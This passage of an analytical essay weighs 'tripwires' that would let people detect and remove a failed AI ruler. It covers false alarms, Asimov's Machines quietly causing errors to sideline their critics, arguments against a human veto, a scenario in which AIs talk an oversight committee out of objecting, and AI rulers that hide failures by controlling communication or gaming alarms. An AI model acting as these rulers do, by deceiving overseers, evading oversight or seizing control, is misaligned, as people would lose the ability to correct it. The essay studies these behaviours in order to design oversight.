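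People today would also leave things off their lists, and they disagree about which things. In *Better Futures*, an essay series partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) describes how the present world looks from several moral perspectives. Opponents of abortion see more than 70 million wrongful deaths a year. People who give equal weight to everyone's welfare, wherever they live, see rich countries letting millions of children die of preventable diseases. Each group sees what it considers a catastrophe but has not persuaded everyone else to treat it as one.

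Popper expected people to agree about the worst evils partly because the victims could describe them. Without such testimony, people have to decide whose suffering counts before they can judge whether a ruler has failed.

A society could also make its blind spots permanent. In 1861, the US Congress passed a constitutional amendment that would have stopped the federal government from ever abolishing slavery, but too few states ratified it. Williams cites this amendment as a reason to prefer laws that expire unless people who have lived under them renew them. People could similarly review their tripwires every ten years. They could make tripwires harder to remove than to add, to stop a ruler from using the reviews to weaken the list.

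### Animals

If people are overlooking a moral catastrophe now, the treatment of farmed animals is a leading candidate. Americans slaughter about 100 million pigs a year. Williams supposes that a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a human, and that the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness:

100 million × 0.01 = 1 million

On these assumptions, the slaughter is as bad as killing a million people a year. If a pig were a ten-thousandth as conscious as a person, the equivalent would be 10,000 people. Nobody knows how to measure this ratio. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery each year, and think this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human welfare over recent centuries.

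Not everyone accepts such comparisons. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued in *The Animals Issue* (1992) that morality consists of rules that rational agents could agree to live by. Animals cannot take part in such an agreement, so he concluded that they have no direct moral claims, although cruelty to them may reveal a bad character. One objection is that babies cannot take part either. Carruthers replied that excluding some humans would make a society unstable and open to abuse, but this makes a baby's protection depend on its usefulness to everyone else. A more modest sceptic could accept that pigs suffer and still deny that any number of pigs' deaths is as bad as a massacre of people.

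Suppose an AI ruler made eggs cheaper by moving twice as many hens into cages. Most people would notice only the price. Anyone who visited a farm could see that the hens could not spread their wings, so a tripwire for this would need no instruments. But getting people to adopt one would be difficult, especially if they relied on cheap eggs.

### Digital minds

A digital mind would be software that has experiences, if that is possible. The philosopher John Searle doubted that running a program could be enough to produce a mind, noting that a computer simulation of a rainstorm does not get anyone wet. David Chalmers disagreed, using a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person would still behave normally and insist that nothing had changed. Chalmers found it implausible that their experience could fade away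 during the process, and concluded that a suitably organised machine could be conscious.

Even if Chalmers is right, observers could not easily tell which machines were suffering. An injured dog limps without being taught to, but developers can train an AI to say that it is in pain or to deny it, so neither answer is good evidence. They might also run a billion copies in one building, which would look from outside like a data centre that forecasts the weather.

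MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two mistakes people could make with digital minds. If people treated them as property, they might suffer or live much worse lives than they could have. If people gave them votes, they could soon outnumber humans and take control of society. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AIs that revise their values through reflection should make the most important decisions, partly because continued human control could leave digital minds, among others, without a voice. If Searle was right, people who gave up power for that reason would be protecting software that feels nothing.

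### Value that nobody creates

A governing AI could improve or worsen the lives of animals, and of digital minds if they ever exist. Some philosophers also count it as a loss when good lives never begin. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a future with no visible disaster could lose most of its possible value in this and other ways.

They measure a future's value by comparing it with gambles. A future has half the value of the best achievable one if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between that best future and human extinction. They then describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and almost entirely as they choose, war has ended, nature has been restored, and hardly any animal suffers. This future would set off no sensible tripwire, yet it might achieve only a tiny fraction of the value that was possible.

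About 20 billion galaxies may be within reach of a civilisation that starts from Earth. If the value of the future grows in proportion to the number of good lives, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way but went no further would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Its people would feel no loss, because settling other galaxies would not improve their own lives.

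Another reason is that several things may all have to go well. In a simple model, MacAskill and Moorhouse score a future from 0 to 1 on each of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and multiply the scores. If a future scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth, its value is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.07

This future has lost 93% of its possible value, although its average score is 0.74, because the model multiplies the factor scores. Someone who thought success on one factor could make up for failure on another might average the scores instead and judge the same future fairly good. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* also objects that the model has no negative scores, so it cannot represent a future that is worse than nothing.

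People may also disagree about which future is best. Bentham's Bulldog compares two views of how to value a population. On the total view, people add up everyone's wellbeing. On a critical-level view, an extra life makes the world better only if its wellbeing exceeds some minimum. Suppose that the minimum is 10, and that a ruler has to choose between these populations:

| Population | Value on the total view | Value on the critical-level view |
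|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people with wellbeing of 100 each | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| 10 million people with wellbeing of 1 each | 10,000,000 | −90,000,000 |

On the total view, the small population has only 1% of the value of the large one. On the critical-level view, the large one is a disaster. People in either population could honestly say that their lives were worth living, and nothing they observed would show which view was right.

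### Whether the uncreated can lose anything

Many philosophers deny that failing to create happy people is a loss that counts. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, gives the example of a third child she could have had but did not. She accepts that the child would have benefited from a happy life, but she defends a principle on which a person's loss counts against an outcome only if that person exists at some time in it. On this view, parents have no duty to have a child, though they should treat any children they have well.

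In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer explains the idea in terms of complaints. If someone is never created, nobody exists to complain about it, but a person who was created and only suffered for 60 years would have a lot to complain about.

Critics argue that it is hard to defend treating the creation of miserable people as bad but the creation of happy people as not good. *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* examines a common argument that creating happy people is not good. The argument assumes that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing. By the same reasoning, creating miserable people would not be bad. Roberts avoids this result by counting a miserable child's suffering in the outcome where the child exists.

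Jeff McMahan, the philosopher she is answering, thinks that if a possible child's misery is a reason not to create it, a possible child's happiness should be a reason to create it. They disagree about whether a loss has to happen to someone who exists. That requirement fits how most people think about having children, but it has the uncomfortable implication that the future lives prevented by extinction would not count as a loss.

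Roberts discusses an example by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, in which a pill makes everyone alive as happy as possible but infertile. If an AI ruler persuaded everyone to take it, people would soon notice that no babies were being born. McMahan would call this loss of future lives a catastrophe. On Roberts's principle, the missing children would not count against the pill. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, argues that what can make extinction wrong is the pain, death and psychological trauma it causes to people who exist. The last generation's grief might therefore still be a reason to refuse the pill.

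Other people might accept that more happy lives would make the world better but doubt that the absence of those lives should be classed with mass death. Someone who earns £30,000 a year but could have earned £3 million has missed out on more than most burglars could steal, but nobody has robbed them. Williams used "moral catastrophe" for wrongdoing, while MacAskill and Moorhouse use it mainly for lost value, so a catastrophe in their sense may have no wrongdoer or victim.

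The two also admit that their conclusion is counterintuitive. If a wonderful future had less than 60% of the best future's value, people who cared only about which prospect was better should prefer a gamble with a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction. A ruler that took this gamble would horrify many people. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse adds that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value could still be far better than the present world, and that all the joy in it would be real.

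### What the dispute means for tripwires

MacAskill supposes, for illustration, that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding extinction or a similar catastrophe this century, and that if it does, the future will have 10% of the best possible value. The expected value is 8% of the best (0.8 × 10%). If tripwires prevented every such catastrophe, it would rise to only 10%. If the risk stayed the same but the survivors achieved the best future, it would rise to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. On this view, the failures that ordinary people could recognise are a small part of what can go wrong.

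If failing to create good lives wrongs nobody, most of that gap disappears, and famine, imprisonment and other harms to living people matter much more. Visible failures could then make up most of the danger, provided that hidden harms to people, such as a slow poison, matter less. But someone who accepts this view still has to decide how much animals and digital minds matter, because they can suffer once they exist. Someone who doesn't mind if galaxies stay empty could still object if an AI ruler filled them with suffering.

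## False alarms and mistaken corrections

People who see a disaster clearly could still make things worse by removing the AI that governs them. The AI might have had nothing to do with the disaster, or it might have accepted some deaths to prevent many more.

### Small errors in a perfect economy

In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), people try to judge an AI ruler by its mistakes. Four giant computers called the Machines run the world's economy and have ended war and unemployment. Then small things go wrong. A steel company produces 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule, and a food plant in China lays off workers. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, fears that the Machines are failing.

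He cannot have them checked. Engineers used each generation of computers to design the next, and after ten generations no human can follow the result. When Byerley asks a Machine to explain the surplus steel, it answers: "The matter admits of no explanation." He has to work from the results, which fit several explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What people should do if it is true |
|---|---|---|
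| The Machines are breaking down | Waste in Asia has risen from about 0.001% of production to just under 0.1% | Repair them or shut them down |
| Opponents are sabotaging the economy | Several of the people in charge where things went wrong belong to a group that opposes the Machines | Stop the saboteurs |
| The Machines are causing the errors for everyone's good | The same people are losing their jobs and influence | Leave the Machines alone |
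| The Machines are causing the errors to keep power | The same people are losing their jobs and influence | Remove the Machines |

Byerley concludes that the errors are sabotage. He plans to outlaw the group and bar its members from responsible jobs, although he knows that this will mean losing some civil liberties. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin replies that the Machines allow for disobedience when they give instructions, so disobedience could not have caused the errors. She thinks the Machines caused the errors themselves, to move their opponents into jobs where they could do no damage, because humanity would suffer far more if anyone destroyed the Machines.

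Calvin admits that she is guessing. Her guess depends on the First Law, a rule built into all Asimov's robots that forbids them to harm humans. Without that rule, the evidence would fit the last explanation in the table just as well.

One character, the canal engineer Francisco Villafranca, does have evidence against a Machine. He insists that the figures it gave him before part of the canal caved in were different from those officials get when they run his data through it again. The officials conclude that the mistake was his. If he had kept the first answer in a copy that the Machine could not alter, they could have found out who was right.

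The errors in the story are far too small to set off a tripwire for catastrophe, so people would lose little by waiting for better evidence. In a larger disaster, they might have to act before they could rule out any of the explanations.

### Deaths that prevent more deaths

Suppose an AI ruler foresees an epidemic that would kill 50,000 people. It orders everyone to take a vaccine, which protects those who take it but will kill 500 of them within days. Families can see these deaths and trace them to the order. If people remove the ruler and stop the vaccinations after 100 deaths, when a fifth of the population has had the vaccine, they will prevent the other 400 vaccine deaths, but about 40,000 people will then die in the epidemic.

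A ruler that had poisoned 500 people could tell the same story about an epidemic. People could distinguish the two cases more easily if the ruler had to announce, before the first injection, how many deaths it expected. If it predicted about 500, people could vote on whether to accept them and set the tripwire at 700. If 2,000 people then died, they would know that the ruler had misjudged the vaccine or lied about it. They would still have to trust the ruler that the epidemic was real, unless it had already reached somewhere they could visit. If they let anyone refuse the vaccine, they could see later whether those who refused fell ill.

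Some plans might work only if the ruler kept them secret. Calvin thinks the Machine gave no explanation because people would be unhappy to learn how completely it controlled their future. But people could hardly make an exception for secret plans, since any ruler could claim to have one. They would have to accept that a tripwire might occasionally stop a good ruler with good reasons for secrecy.

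### Precautions that look needless

A precaution can also work so well that people think it was a waste. If an AI ruler strengthens a city's flood walls and the next storm does no damage, residents may conclude that the storm was mild and the money was wasted. If it imposes a three-week curfew and no epidemic comes, they will have felt the loss of freedom every evening without seeing any benefit.

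Voters seem to judge human governments in much the same way. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal spending with presidential election results across 3,141 US counties from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent money on disaster relief, most of which went to individuals. On average, it gained no votes from spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and training for firefighters. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle, and about $15 in total.

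If the next dollar spent on preparedness does as much good as the average one, a government that moves $100 million from preparedness to relief can gain votes while exposing people to about $1.5 billion more damage. Healy and Malhotra think this helps explain why the United States has spent so little on preparing for disasters.

The paper suggests several reasons for the voters' behaviour but does not test which is right. People may prefer a payment of their own to a benefit they share, and news media may find a rescue more interesting than a flood wall. The disaster may also come after the leader who prepared for it has left office. Even when it does come, nobody can observe how much damage it would have done without the preparations.

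An AI ruler that depended on public approval would have the same incentive to neglect the walls and be generous after the flood. A tripwire could help correct this. If people agreed to remove the ruler whenever a flood killed more than 100 residents, however good the relief was, the ruler would have a reason to build the walls. But they would sometimes remove a ruler that had prepared as well as anyone could.

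### Whom voters blame

Some research suggests that people often punish leaders for bad luck. In *Blind Retrospection*, the political scientists Achen and Bartels reported that voters regularly turn against governments after droughts, floods and even shark attacks, as long as somebody can blame the government for the event or the response to it. People who judged an AI ruler in this way would make many mistaken corrections.

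In the summer of 1916, sharks killed four people off New Jersey. Resorts along the shore were three-quarters empty at the height of the season, and President Woodrow Wilson took some of the blame for not solving the problem. In November, Wilson's share of the vote in the four shore counties was about three percentage points lower than Achen and Bartels would have expected without the attacks.

Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, examined all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. They estimated that an attack lowered the vote for the president's party by half a percentage point in the county where it happened, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. They also ran almost 600 comparisons of coastal and inland counties in elections without any shark attacks. The difference was as large as the one in New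 Jersey in 32% of these comparisons and statistically significant in 27%, although a reliable test should find a significant difference only about 5% of the time when there is no effect. Coastal counties evidently often vote differently for other reasons, so sharks may not have caused Wilson's losses on the shore.

Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, replied that they would not expect most shark attacks to affect votes, because few ruin a local economy or lead anyone to blame the president. They also pointed to evidence their critics had not addressed, which showed that voters across the twentieth century usually punished the party in power for droughts and wet spells.

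The two sides now agree that shark attacks do not generally reduce presidents' votes, according to a reply by Fowler and Hall quoted in *Just when you thought it was safe to go back* (2019). In *How Should We Think about Replicating Observational Studies?*, researchers who had retested a similar claim, that college football results influence elections, agreed with its critics that the evidence was weaker than earlier work had suggested, but thought the critics went too far.

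The evidence on droughts is therefore more useful than the sharks, but voters who punish a government after a natural disaster may not be making a mistake. Fowler and Hall mention an argument by Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg that a disaster can reveal how competent a leader is. Suppose that residents think their ruler is as likely to have neglected the flood wall as to have maintained it. In a severe storm, a neglected wall fails 60% of the time and a maintained one 20% of the time. If the wall fails, the chance that the ruler neglected it is

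0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%

The ruler did not cause the storm, but the residents have good reason to trust it less.

Achen and Bartels also stress that suffering seldom affects an election unless politicians or other groups make it a political issue. They found that voters did not punish the government in two historical cases where nobody explicitly blamed it. An AI ruler's rivals might therefore persuade people to remove it over an earthquake, and a ruler with influence over the news could escape blame for a famine. Naming the tripwire in advance would limit both dangers, though an earthquake could still cause a false alarm.

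### The case against a human veto

In June 2026 Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, argued against letting humans veto the decisions of a wise and superintelligent AI. He reasons that an AI that makes better decisions than people will usually be right when they disagree, so a veto would mostly block good decisions. He compares this to letting a beginner overrule the moves of Magnus Carlsen, one of the strongest chess players in history. A human and a chess computer together could once beat a stronger computer. Adelstein expects humans working with AI to have a similar advantage in government, but only until AI is far enough ahead.

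Adelstein also thinks people would use a veto in the wrong places. They tend to correct the moral errors they least mind correcting, so the remaining errors are the ones they would most resist giving up. If the suffering of wild animals matters a great deal, for example, people might still block any serious attempt to reduce it. They might also be too slow to review decisions the AI had to make quickly.

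The chess comparison is a good argument against a veto over every move. A beginner would probably stop Carlsen from sacrificing his queen, even if it would win the game, much as people might stop the vaccine after the first deaths. But a veto could be limited to gross failures. A team of beginners could drop Carlsen after 20 losses in a row without understanding any of his moves. Unlike a chess team, a society may not survive even one catastrophe, so smaller losses have to trigger its veto, and these are harder to tell from sacrifices.

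The comparison also assumes that the ruler wants what the people want, just as Carlsen wants to win. If he had secretly bet on his opponent, his skill would help him lose without arousing suspicion, and a beginner's veto might be better than none. Adelstein accepts that people should hand over power only with strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims, and after testing them on less important work, such as running a company. The argument therefore concerns a ruler that people already have good reasons to trust, and they have stronger reasons to keep a veto when they are less sure of its aims.

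Adelstein also does not want an early handoff to be final, and would ideally have a legal process, similar to a constitutional convention, through which humans could take power back. They could then reverse the whole arrangement without having a veto over each decision.

One reader posted an AI-written critique of the essay on the website of its publisher, the research organisation Forethought. According to the critique, reversibility would be an illusion, because no law could force AIs that controlled the infrastructure to give up power. An AI that met all of Adelstein's conditions would presumably give up power without being forced. The legal process would be least reliable with an AI that had only appeared to meet them.

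In a Forethought podcast, Adelstein and the researcher Fin Moorhouse also discussed whether to "tie ourselves to the mast" instead, by making handoff irreversible. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens, and people might similarly want protection from their own future panic. An irreversible handoff would stop them from removing a good ruler by mistake, but also from removing a bad one.

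### A committee that stopped objecting

People can also keep a veto in law and stop using it. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters, superintelligent AIs working for the United States have to obey an oversight committee. By July 2028 the AIs have negotiated a complicated treaty with their Chinese counterpart. The committee lets it pass because whenever members objected in the past, the AIs patiently showed them why they were wrong, and the members always ended up agreeing, having only wasted time.

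The committee may be behaving sensibly. If the AI was right the first 50 times, the members will probably be wrong to object the next time. But an AI that could win any argument would also have persuaded them every time, whether or not it was right. They could learn more by writing down what they expected to go wrong each time they gave way, and checking five years later whether it had. This would help them assess the AI's judgement, though an AI with hidden aims could also give good advice for five years.

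A tripwire would give the committee a rule to follow in the worst cases, such as ordering a pause whenever deaths passed a certain number. To prevent the pause, the AI would have to persuade the members to break a rule that the public knew about. But the committee would sometimes have to order a pause even when the AI's explanation for the deaths was true.

Kokotajlo expects most of the powerful people in charge of AI to put AIs too early in a position to take over, and to keep requiring human approval for decisions long after this has stopped being useful. By then, the human veto would delay a loyal AI's good decisions without being able to stop a disloyal AI.

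### How much an alarm should count

Whether people should act on an alarm depends on how likely it is to be right and on what each kind of mistake would cost. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an AI ruler has failed catastrophically. If it has failed, the tripwire goes off 80% of the time, and if it has not, the tripwire goes off 10% of the time. Among 1,000 rulers like this, the average results would be:

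| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler has failed | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| The ruler has not failed | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

After an alarm, the chance that the ruler has failed is

40 ÷ 135 ≈ 30%

Most alarms are false because there are so many more good rulers than failed ones. Adelstein would therefore be right that the AI is usually in the right when people want to overrule it. They may still have good reason to act, because a catastrophe could cost them much more than the loss of a good ruler. On average, correcting the ruler pays if

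40 × loss averted > 95 × cost of a mistaken correction

or, dividing both sides by 40, if the loss averted is more than about 2.4 times the cost of a mistaken correction. Suppose that 10,000 people would die if a country removed a good ruler, because humans would run its hospitals less well. People should then remove the ruler after an alarm only if removing a failed one would save more than about 24,000 lives. Only the harm that they can still prevent counts. If a failed ruler has already killed nearly everyone it is going to kill, or can refuse to leave, they will avert very little by trying to remove it.

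The result depends heavily on how often a good ruler sets off the tripwire. With the other figures unchanged:

| Chance that a good ruler sets off the tripwire | Chance of failure after an alarm | How many times the cost of a mistaken correction the loss averted must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81% | 0.24 |
| 5% | 46% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 30% | 2.4 |
| 30% | 12% | 7.1 |

A ruler that could influence the tripwire could also make alarms less informative. If a failed ruler reduced its chance of setting off an alarm to 10%, the same as a good ruler's, people couldn't use an alarm to judge whether their ruler had failed.

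False alarms would also accumulate. If a good ruler has a 10% chance of setting off the tripwire each year, it has about a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten years (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If people removed their ruler after every alarm, they would keep removing good ones, as voters do when they follow Ferejohn's cut-off. They might also get so used to false alarms that they ignored a real one.

### Removing the ruler or pausing it

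A pause can be much better than removal when people are unsure what caused an alarm. Suppose a failed ruler will kill 100,000 more people unless people stop it, and removing a good ruler would cause 50,000 deaths. A correct removal would save only twice as many people as a mistaken removal would kill, so people should not remove the ruler because of the alarm alone.

They could instead suspend it for a month, run essential services themselves and investigate. Suppose that each pause costs 2,000 lives and stops the ruler from doing any more harm while it lasts. The investigators use new evidence. They correctly condemn 80% of the failed rulers and wrongly condemn 10% of the good ones. For the 135 alarms, the average results are:

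| | Remove at once | Pause and investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Failed rulers removed | 40 | 32 |
| Good rulers removed | 95 | 9.5 |
| Lives saved by removing failed rulers | 4,000,000 | 3,200,000 |
| Lives lost by removing good rulers | 4,750,000 | 475,000 |
| Lives lost during pauses | 0 | 270,000 |
| Overall effect | 750,000 lives lost | 2,455,000 lives saved |

The investigators miss eight failed rulers but save most of the good ones from removal. They could not protect the good ones if they only recounted the same deaths or relied on records the ruler kept, because they would probably repeat the mistake that caused the false alarm.

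People would also have to be able to manage without the ruler during a temporary handback. In this example, a pause does more good than ignoring the alarm as long as it causes fewer than about 20,000 deaths. If nobody remembered how to run the power stations or distribute food, a month-long pause could easily kill more people than that.

Some failures would leave no time for an investigation, and a hostile ruler might use the delay to prepare its defences. People could therefore agree in advance to pause the ruler after a rise in deaths that a good ruler could have caused or failed to prevent, and to remove it at once for something a good ruler would almost never do, such as ordering its machines to fire on an unarmed crowd.

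## How much of the risk these warnings cover

Coverage is the share of the total risk from an AI ruler that comes from failures that would set off a working tripwire. To calculate it, people would need to know how likely each kind of failure is, how bad it would be and how often they could catch it. Nobody has these numbers, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine even the odds that AI will kill off humanity. A rough calculation can still show which of these numbers matter most.

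### Extinction, collapse and dystopia

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by the future they lock humanity into: extinction, unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation survives in a terrible form.

Sudden extinction would set off the tripwire for mass death, but nobody would be left to respond. A slow extinction would give people much more time. If an AI ruler's policies made everyone infertile, for example, maternity wards would be empty within a year, and people would have decades to look for a cure.

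Even a takeover that left survivors might come too late for a tripwire to help. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power. It guesses that a takeover would lead to extinction about 25% of the time, and that about 35% of people would die in the other cases. The survivors would see the deaths but have no power to respond. An earlier takeover attempt that failed would be a better warning, because it might also kill many people but would leave the rest in control. The guesses about deaths are very uncertain. The post puts the chance that the AIs would care at least slightly about keeping humans alive at perhaps 85%, while one reader put it at no more than 10–15%.

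An unrecoverable collapse would trigger the warnings for hunger and mass death early, when food deliveries failed. People would then have to act while they could still run farms and power stations without the AI. They could not yet tell whether the collapse would last ten years or forever, so they would have to respond the same way to either.

Ord's dystopias differ in how many of their inhabitants want them, and in some cases nobody does. The writer Scott Alexander imagined a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anyone who breaks either rule. The citizens all hate the system but obey because they fear each other. A tripwire for suffering would go off on the first day, but each citizen would wait for someone else to act.

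In other dystopias, such as George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, some people enforce the system on the rest. The first bans and mass arrests would set off a tripwire for lost freedoms, probably while people could still organise.

A dystopia that its inhabitants wanted, like the one in *Brave New World*, might never set off a tripwire. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme version, in which people hand over more and more to software until no conscious being is left. The software might still claim to be conscious and to have a life worth living.

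### Which failures meet the four conditions

The table below applies the four conditions to the main kinds of failure. Each verdict assumes that the conditions to its left are met. For example, the last verdict in the row for spread-out deaths assumes that people have already discovered the deaths and their cause.

| Failure | Visible? | Traceable to the ruler? | Noticed in time? | People still able to act? |
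|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated killing | Yes: the next town sees the fire | Usually, though officials in Bengal blamed hoarders | Often, unless the first attack kills everyone | Doubtful: Chinese villagers could not stop the famine they saw |
| Spread-out deaths | Rarely: Vioxx's victims looked like other heart patients | Rarely: people would need a controlled trial | Doubtful: Vioxx was on sale for over five years | Probably: most people are alive and free |
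| Open repression | Yes: a curfew affects every home | Yes: the ruler gives the order | Yes, if people act on the first ban | Doubtful: people under curfew cannot easily meet |
| Quiet loss of freedom | Rarely: few people try to use the freedom | Doubtful: critics go to prison for poaching | Rarely: a town may wait years for an attempt | Probably, while people can still organise |
| Broken promise | Yes, if people can check it, unlike the Medicare breach | Yes, if it concerns the ruler's own conduct | Often: the breach may come before any harm | Only if people have kept the skills to take over |
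| Slow disempowerment | Partly: people see lost jobs but not lost influence | Doubtful: voters may blame politicians | Rarely: hunger may come decades later | Rarely: the ruler no longer needs people |
| Contented dystopia | Rarely: people feel happy, as on soma | Often: the ruler may condition people openly | Rarely: conditioning starts in childhood | Rarely: people would defend the ruler |
| Unseen victims | Partly: people can visit caged hens but cannot see software suffer | Often: the ruler sets farming policy | Doubtful: surgeons were still operating on babies without anaesthetic in 1985 | Yes, but many would not want to |
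| Uncreated value | No: nobody exists to miss it | Only in theory | No: nothing happens that people could notice | Perhaps, if they agreed that it was a loss |

The warnings work best for concentrated killing, open repression and broken promises. Their main weakness, shown in the last column, is that people may recognise all three and still be unable to remove the ruler. People could probably do something about spread-out deaths and quiet losses of freedom, but they seldom find out about them.

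### Calculating coverage

To get from these verdicts to a figure, people would multiply each failure's share of the total risk by the chance that it meets all four conditions, and add up the results:

coverage = sum of (share of the risk × chance of meeting all four conditions)

The four conditions multiply too. If each one holds nine times in ten, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all four hold is

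0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 66%

A third of failures would therefore escape tripwires that seemed reliable at every step. Far more would escape if one condition were weak. If people were still able to act only 20% of the time, and the other three conditions stayed at 90%, the tripwires would work for only about 15% of failures.

Estimates of each scenario's share of the risk are harder to find. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause. The 75 who replied gave, on average, between 15% and 18% to each of five named scenarios and 25% to "other scenarios" (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021).

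Two of the five, a war between humans and the deliberate misuse of AI, could happen without an AI ruler, so the following sum leaves them out. It gives the remaining three 15% each. The weights come from the survey, but the chances of meeting all four conditions are illustrative:

| Scenario | Closest failure in the catalogue | Weight | Chance of meeting all four conditions (illustrative) | Weight × chance |
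|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single hostile AI quickly takes over the world | Concentrated killing | 15 | 5% | 0.75 |
| Many AIs come to seek influence, then fail catastrophically | Concentrated killing | 15 | 10% | 1.5 |
| AIs pursue easily measured goals instead of what people want | Slow disempowerment | 15 | 10% | 1.5 |
| Other scenarios | Unknown | 25 | 20% | 5 |
| Total | | 70 | | 8.75 |

Coverage is then 8.75 ÷ 70 = 12.5%. For AIs that seek influence, a 10% chance might come from combining four estimates. Their failure might be visible 90% of the time, traceable in 80% of the visible cases, and noticed in time in 35% of the traceable cases. The people who notice might still be able to act in 40% of the cases noticed in time. Multiplying these gives about 10%.

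More than half of the coverage comes from "other scenarios", where the guess is based on the least evidence. Few of the scenarios respondents described under this heading had been made public. Coverage would be about 5% if tripwires caught none of the "other scenarios", and about 27% if they caught 60%.

The researchers also disagreed sharply. For every option, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Clarke later warned a reader against using the results to compare priorities, partly because the scenarios overlap. The estimates are also more than six years old, and the respondents made them before seeing anything like today's AI.

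### Why newer surveys do not settle the weights

Newer surveys are larger but do not divide the risk in this way. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 risks from AI. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for 18 of these risks, assuming nobody took extra precautions. Dangerous capabilities came highest, at 21.5%. Extreme centralisation of power was also among the five most severe risks.

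The 18 probabilities add up to at least 180%, so they cannot be shares of one total. Many of the risks overlap, so one disaster could belong to several. The researchers warn against combining the probabilities into a single figure, according to MIT Sloan. Their definition of catastrophe would also distort any estimate of coverage. It includes a financial loss of more than $100 billion as well as the deaths of more than a million people, and it does not directly include harm to animals or AI systems.

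Another survey asked about extinction and disempowerment in a single question. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), AI researchers in 2023 gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Someone who feared a sudden massacre and someone who feared a comfortable loss of influence could both have answered 5%, although a tripwire would work very differently in the two cases. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models how different AI futures would affect economic growth, found no expert estimates that split such totals into a probability for each outcome.

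Mixing the two routes together can also make a tripwire look better than it is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates them in a formula, which in words is:

total risk = (chance of a catastrophe × chance of never recovering from it) + chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe, a 50% chance that people never recover if it happens, and a 10% chance that they permanently lose control without a catastrophe. The total risk is 20%, with 10% from each path. If good tripwires cut the chance of never recovering from 50% to 10%, they would remove four-fifths of the risk from catastrophes, but the total would fall only to 12%.

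### How several tripwires can fail together

A society with many tripwires might seem safe even if each of them is unreliable. If it has four, and each has an independent 50% chance of detecting a failed ruler, the chance that at least one goes off is

1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%

But the four tripwires may not be independent. Half of all failed rulers could, for example, control every means of communication well enough to defeat all four, while the other half set off all four. Each tripwire would still work half the time, but the chance that at least one goes off would be only 50%, the same as with a single tripwire.

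A governing AI that controls communication is dangerous because most of these warnings rely on people sharing what they know. A family knows when it is hungry, but it depends on others to learn that the next province is hungry too. The AI could also hide arrests, invent reasons for closed borders and report that it had kept every promise. People would notice if it cut the telephone lines, but they would have much more trouble noticing that it had altered a few words in their neighbours' messages.

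Even if people could communicate freely, checks that work independently of one another on a central bank could all fail at once on a far more capable governing AI. Rost argues that they all depend on overseers being able to judge performance for themselves. Legislators might get all the AI's records but not understand them, hear its testimony but be unable to assess it, and impose penalties that it could avoid.

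The same weakness affects legitimacy as well as accountability. Citizens can accept a ruler's justifications as legitimate only if they understand them, and they can challenge its decisions only if they can tell which ones to challenge. Rost argues that legitimacy, accountability and freedom from domination therefore stop being separate protections once the gap in ability between ruler and citizens is wide enough. The ability to correct the ruler may also fail, but for other reasons.

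Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, looked for signs of strain in existing institutions by rating six ways of overseeing AI, from the rules for sentencing software to AI companies' voluntary commitments. Legitimacy and freedom from domination were under strain more consistently than the ability to correct the systems. This is weak evidence that the gap in ability is to blame. One person gave all the ratings, and the most capable AI systems also had some of the weakest institutions overseeing them, so poor design of those institutions could explain the pattern equally well.

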